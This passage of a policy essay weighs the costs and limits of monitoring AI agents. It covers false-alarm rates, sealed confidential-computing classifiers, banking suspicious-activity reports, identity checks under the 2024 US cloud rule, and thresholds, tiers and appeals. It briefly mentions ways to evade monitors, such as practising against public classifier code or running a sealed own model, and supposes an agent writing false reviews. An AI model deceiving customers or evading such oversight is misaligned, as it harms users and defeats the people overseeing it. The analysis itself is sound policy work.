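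Opening logs only after an alarm works well if the target is rare. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, 200 of which are preparing serious attacks, and its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. Reviewers would open about 1,180 accounts. About 85% of those would belong to innocent customers, which is uncomfortable, but 99.9% of honest customers would keep their privacy.

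General agents are not rare, and most are lawful. If 100,000 of the million accounts run one, a classifier of the same quality that looks for agents would flag about 91,000 accounts, whose logs would then be opened. An authority that wants to know about every general agent would therefore have to open many logs. Keeping the number small requires an alarm that responds to harm, as the systems from Anthropic and OpenAI do, or to a much narrower feature than being an agent.

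Confidential computing could let software examine everything while no person sees anything. The chip encrypts the memory that a program uses, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for proof of what is running:

1. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the loaded software.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
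3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program outsiders have inspected.
4. If they match, the customer sends the prompts in a form that only that program can decrypt.

With remote attestation, a provider can prove that it does not read prompts if the sealed program contains only the model and deletes everything afterwards. But the provider then also cannot notice when a shop agent starts writing false reviews. Strengthening the privacy guarantee for honest users such as a translator therefore leaves the provider less able to act against anyone else.

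A sealed program could also contain a classifier that releases one short label, such as "open-ended goal with payment access". The customer could verify that the program releases nothing else, and an authority could verify that the classifier ran. This is the most promising way to distinguish agents from services without a person reading anyone's contracts. For a hosted model, it might add little expense beyond running the classifier.

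Even the label reveals something about the customer, and someone has to choose the labels. A government that can require a label for open-ended agents could later require one for union organisers. Attestation helps if the code is public, because outsiders would see the change, but people could also use the public code to practise evading the classifier. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. If the classifier mislabels the translation firm, nobody at the provider can check the mistake until the firm reveals the documents it wanted to protect. Each update also changes the program's hash, so someone has to inspect the program again.

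A dishonest host can also attack the hardware, since it has physical access to the machine and the cheap attacks on Nvidia's version require only that.

Sealing also works for customers who bring their own model. Someone who rents a few chips can load an open-weight model and an agent loop into protected memory, and the host will see a hash it doesn't recognise and some encrypted traffic. The host could prevent this on its own machines by running only programs on an approved list, but then nobody could rent a chip for private work without first showing someone else the software.

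## What monitoring costs lawful users

Monitoring can also hurt people who have nothing confidential to protect. If a provider wrongly suspends the shop agent for fraud, refunds stop while the owner looks for someone who can undo the mistake. Even customers the provider never flags face higher prices and slower sign-ups because of the checks.

### Rare offences and false alarms

Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day, and 100 of them do something the law prohibits. A detector catches 95% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

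true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95
false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

About one alarm in 1,050 is true. Catching every prohibited session would add only five true alarms, so the share of lawful sessions wrongly flagged matters far more. If engineers cut that share to 0.01%, false alarms fall to about 1,000 a day, and one alarm in eleven or twelve is true.

These inputs are illustrative, and the closest real figures measure other things. Chang and colleagues' 178,799 sessions were only a sample of one day's agent use, and Rahman and Tajdari's rate of about 3% wrong flags was for detecting training. The number of prohibited sessions would depend on what the law prohibited.

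If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the 1% detector would require about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours every day. The better detector would require 23, which a large provider could easily afford.

The better detector could still be a nuisance to an individual user. Someone who runs 20 lawful sessions a day runs 7,300 a year, and at a 0.01% error rate the chance of at least one wrong flag in a year is about 52%. This assumes that errors are random, but a real detector would more likely flag the same people wrongly and repeatedly while leaving most others unflagged.

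The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. If it asks the owner to confirm a payment, which takes 30 seconds, 100,000 false alarms a day take up about 830 hours of users' time in total. That is tolerable for 10 million sessions, but suspending 100,000 lawful sessions a day would not be. However, a confirmation request won't stop a dishonest owner, who will approve the payment.

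### What banks' reports have achieved

Banks have run a similar system for decades. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The 1% detector would produce about 36 million alarms a year, more than seven times the number of suspicious-activity reports.

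Nobody knows what share of the reports proves useful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law-enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. Sources told BuzzFeed News and its partners in a 2020 investigation that most suspicious-activity reports are never read. A later GAO report found that agencies had accessed only a small percentage of the cash reports.

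In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN figures, about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports named subjects of FBI investigations in five major crime programmes, or 0.4% of the year's total. The share of reports used must be higher, because 464 agencies can search the database and an old report may become useful years later.

The reports seem to be more useful for investigating existing suspects than for finding new ones. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, 88.6% had at least one bank filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a filing. If AI monitoring worked the same way, its main benefit would come from records that investigators search after they suspect someone. That would spare users most of the false alarms, but it would require providers to keep records on all of them.

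Banks have strong reasons to report too much, because a bank risks much less by reporting an innocent customer than by missing a criminal. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. Regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year between fiscal 2015 and 2018, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), a summary of an earlier GAO study.

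The same incentives have led banks to close the accounts of whole groups of lawful customers, including money-transfer firms that serve immigrants and charities that work in war zones. People in the industry call this de-risking. When the customers in a group each bring in little revenue, refusing them all can be cheaper than examining each one.

A model provider could easily make the same calculation. At Moonshot's prices, the shop agent brings in about $230 a month. If a thorough review of its owner cost $500, that would take more than two months of revenue, before any other expense. The provider might stop serving small shops that give agents access to payments or that are in certain countries.

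### The price of checking identities

The best-documented estimates for computing come from the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed each company would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39.

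At the high end, the cost averages about $93,000 per company. Of the total, $71.5 million goes to checking customers and $72.8 million to keeping the written compliance programme up to date. The cost of updating the programme depends little on how many customers a company has, so it burdens small companies most.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, thought these estimates were far too low. It cited a survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Commerce expected a company to need 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440, to design its programme. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set one up.

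Both sides' numbers are open to doubt. A global bank reviews a corporate client much more thoroughly than most cloud sign-ups would require, and the coalition wanted the department to withdraw the rule. But the industry says official paperwork estimates have been too low before. In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), banks reported spending 21.41 hours on each suspicious-activity report, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

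A scheme that covered inference would involve many more accounts. Checking a million business customers would cost $39 million at Commerce's rate and between $500 million and $4.5 billion at the banks' rates.

### Objections to the cloud rule

Industry groups doubted that the checks would work. A joint letter from several trade associations, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), argued that the checks would do little for national security and would draw effort away from measures that help. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that attackers can use stolen identities, and that a company has to check everyone to find out who is foreign. It also cited a presidential advisory committee, which had concluded in 2023 that such checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. That committee acknowledged that it had seen no rigorous studies of the trade-offs,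 so its conclusion is mostly informed opinion.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks as an important step despite their limits. They wanted the government to postpone the reporting of AI training until allied countries had similar rules, because developers might otherwise move to foreign clouds. The Institute for Security and Technology was more sceptical in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024). It argued that attackers could sign up through American front men and that the checks would be "a mere inconvenience" to a capable foreign state.

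Civil-liberties groups objected mainly to the collection of personal data. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the reporting duty would force companies to break the Stored Communications Act. It also criticised the requirement to keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed or was last active, because the stored data would attract the attackers the rule was meant to stop. In *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative expected governments to demand the data too, and warned of harm to civil-society groups and marginalised people around the world.

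These comments concern a rule for cloud companies, most of whose customers don't run agents. The objection about stolen identities applies equally to model providers. The objection that companies would need to build new systems is weaker for the large ones, because they already trace requests to accounts and suspend customers.

### Who bears the burden

Small developers must pass checks as customers and carry out checks as companies. A start-up that builds a booking assistant on a rented model and sells it to dentists might count as a reseller. The Commerce Department considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could then get access through them. It noted that about 99% of roughly 1,800 American telecommunications resellers have fewer than 500 employees, but it had no data on how many of them sell cloud computing.

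Security researchers will probably trigger a disproportionate share of false alarms, because they search for flaws and write working attacks to fix software. Academic researchers who test how agents misbehave may have a similar problem. A large security company can negotiate an exception with a provider, but a doctoral student may have no contract to negotiate over and little time before a thesis deadline.

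Identity document requirements also exclude some lawful users. According to CDT, only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate would clearly have proved American status under the 2024 proposal. A driving licence would not have been enough, because foreign visitors can get one. Many Americans have no passport, so a cloud company could have treated a citizen as unverified. Refugees and people whose governments refuse them papers would have had even more trouble.

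The rule was aimed at foreign customers, nearly all of whom are lawful. Some have particular reasons to avoid giving their names. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition mentions people under repressive governments who depend on private access to the internet. They could be imprisoned if their customer records leaked.

### Whether large providers would gain

A fixed cost favours providers that can spread it over more customers. If setting up identity checks costs $1 million, a provider with 1,000 customers pays $1,000 for each, and a provider with a million customers pays $1. The larger provider would need a bigger system, but surely not one a thousand times as expensive. There is some evidence for this in banking, where GAO's study found that smaller banks had higher compliance costs relative to their size. Identity checks made up 29% of compliance costs at the 11 institutions in the study,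 and reporting another 28%, according to RegReport.

The cloud market is already concentrated. Allison and Triolo put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two thirds in 2024. They also quote French AI experts who feared that the American plan could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development in other countries.

Microsoft had earlier proposed know-your-customer checks for AI, as Egan and Heim note. But when Commerce published the details of its rule, the company asked it to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Large American providers would probably gain customers from small American ones and lose some to foreign companies that ask fewer questions. Which effect would be larger depends mostly on whether other countries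 adopt similar rules.

### Thresholds, exemptions and trusted users

Supporters of monitoring can answer much of this. For training, they can reasonably point out that the high compute threshold Egan and Heim proposed would seldom affect a student or a shopkeeper. But an inference threshold high enough to exempt small businesses would also exempt the shop agent.

A threshold also needs regular adjustment. The US government set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1972 and never raised it. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and reduced the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. A threshold measured in tokens would go out of date much faster. If customers' use grows tenfold in a year, a threshold that covers only large users today will cover much smaller ones next year.

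Raising a threshold doesn't reduce reporting much when suspicion triggers the report. An earlier GAO study found that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut 2018 cash reports by 65% but suspicious-activity reports by only 21%.

Exemptions for providers are another option. The 2024 proposal would have let a cloud company skip the identity checks if it ran an approved programme against abuse, alone or in a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to make this the normal route, with published minimum standards, and thought foreign companies might join voluntarily. A consortium could help small providers by sharing the cost of detection. But banks' experience suggests that members may not share much information. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to exchange information about suspected money laundering and terrorism, but only about 65,000 suspicious-activity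 reports in fiscal 2025, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange.

Tiered access would give verified users lighter monitoring or more capable models. In the example of 10 million sessions, suppose that verified customers run 90% of them and that unverified customers account for 80 of the 100 prohibited sessions. If the detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, examines only the unverified sessions, false alarms fall from 100,000 to about 10,000 a day. It catches 76 prohibited sessions instead of 95, and about one alarm in 133 is correct.

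Exempting verified users from monitoring would give attackers a reason to steal or buy verified status, and the presidential committee predicted that identity fraud would grow to meet such demand. Monitoring would also fall mainly on people who can't get verified, including those without identity papers. Providers could reduce both problems by monitoring verified users lightly instead of exempting them, and by accepting confirmation from a university or employer in place of a passport.

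OpenAI and Anthropic grant some customers exceptions to content retention, which is a limited version of a tiered system. These exceptions show that a provider can treat trusted customers differently, but they are weak evidence that tiers improve safety, because the terms don't show how many honest applicants a company turns away or how often approved customers abuse the exceptions.

A right of appeal would help people whom a detector wrongly flags, provided they learn why they were flagged. Banks can't fully explain this to customers. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* describes US regulators' guidance that lets a bank discuss possible fraud with a customer as long as it doesn't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Model providers would have a similar reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a full explanation of each flag to avoid the next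 one.

Appealing a block takes time, and a small shop may not survive a month without its agent. The provider could instead leave the agent running with a low spending limit until a person reviews the case. The agent could then still refund a customer for a broken lamp, but a researcher whose whole project depends on the blocked activity would have to wait.
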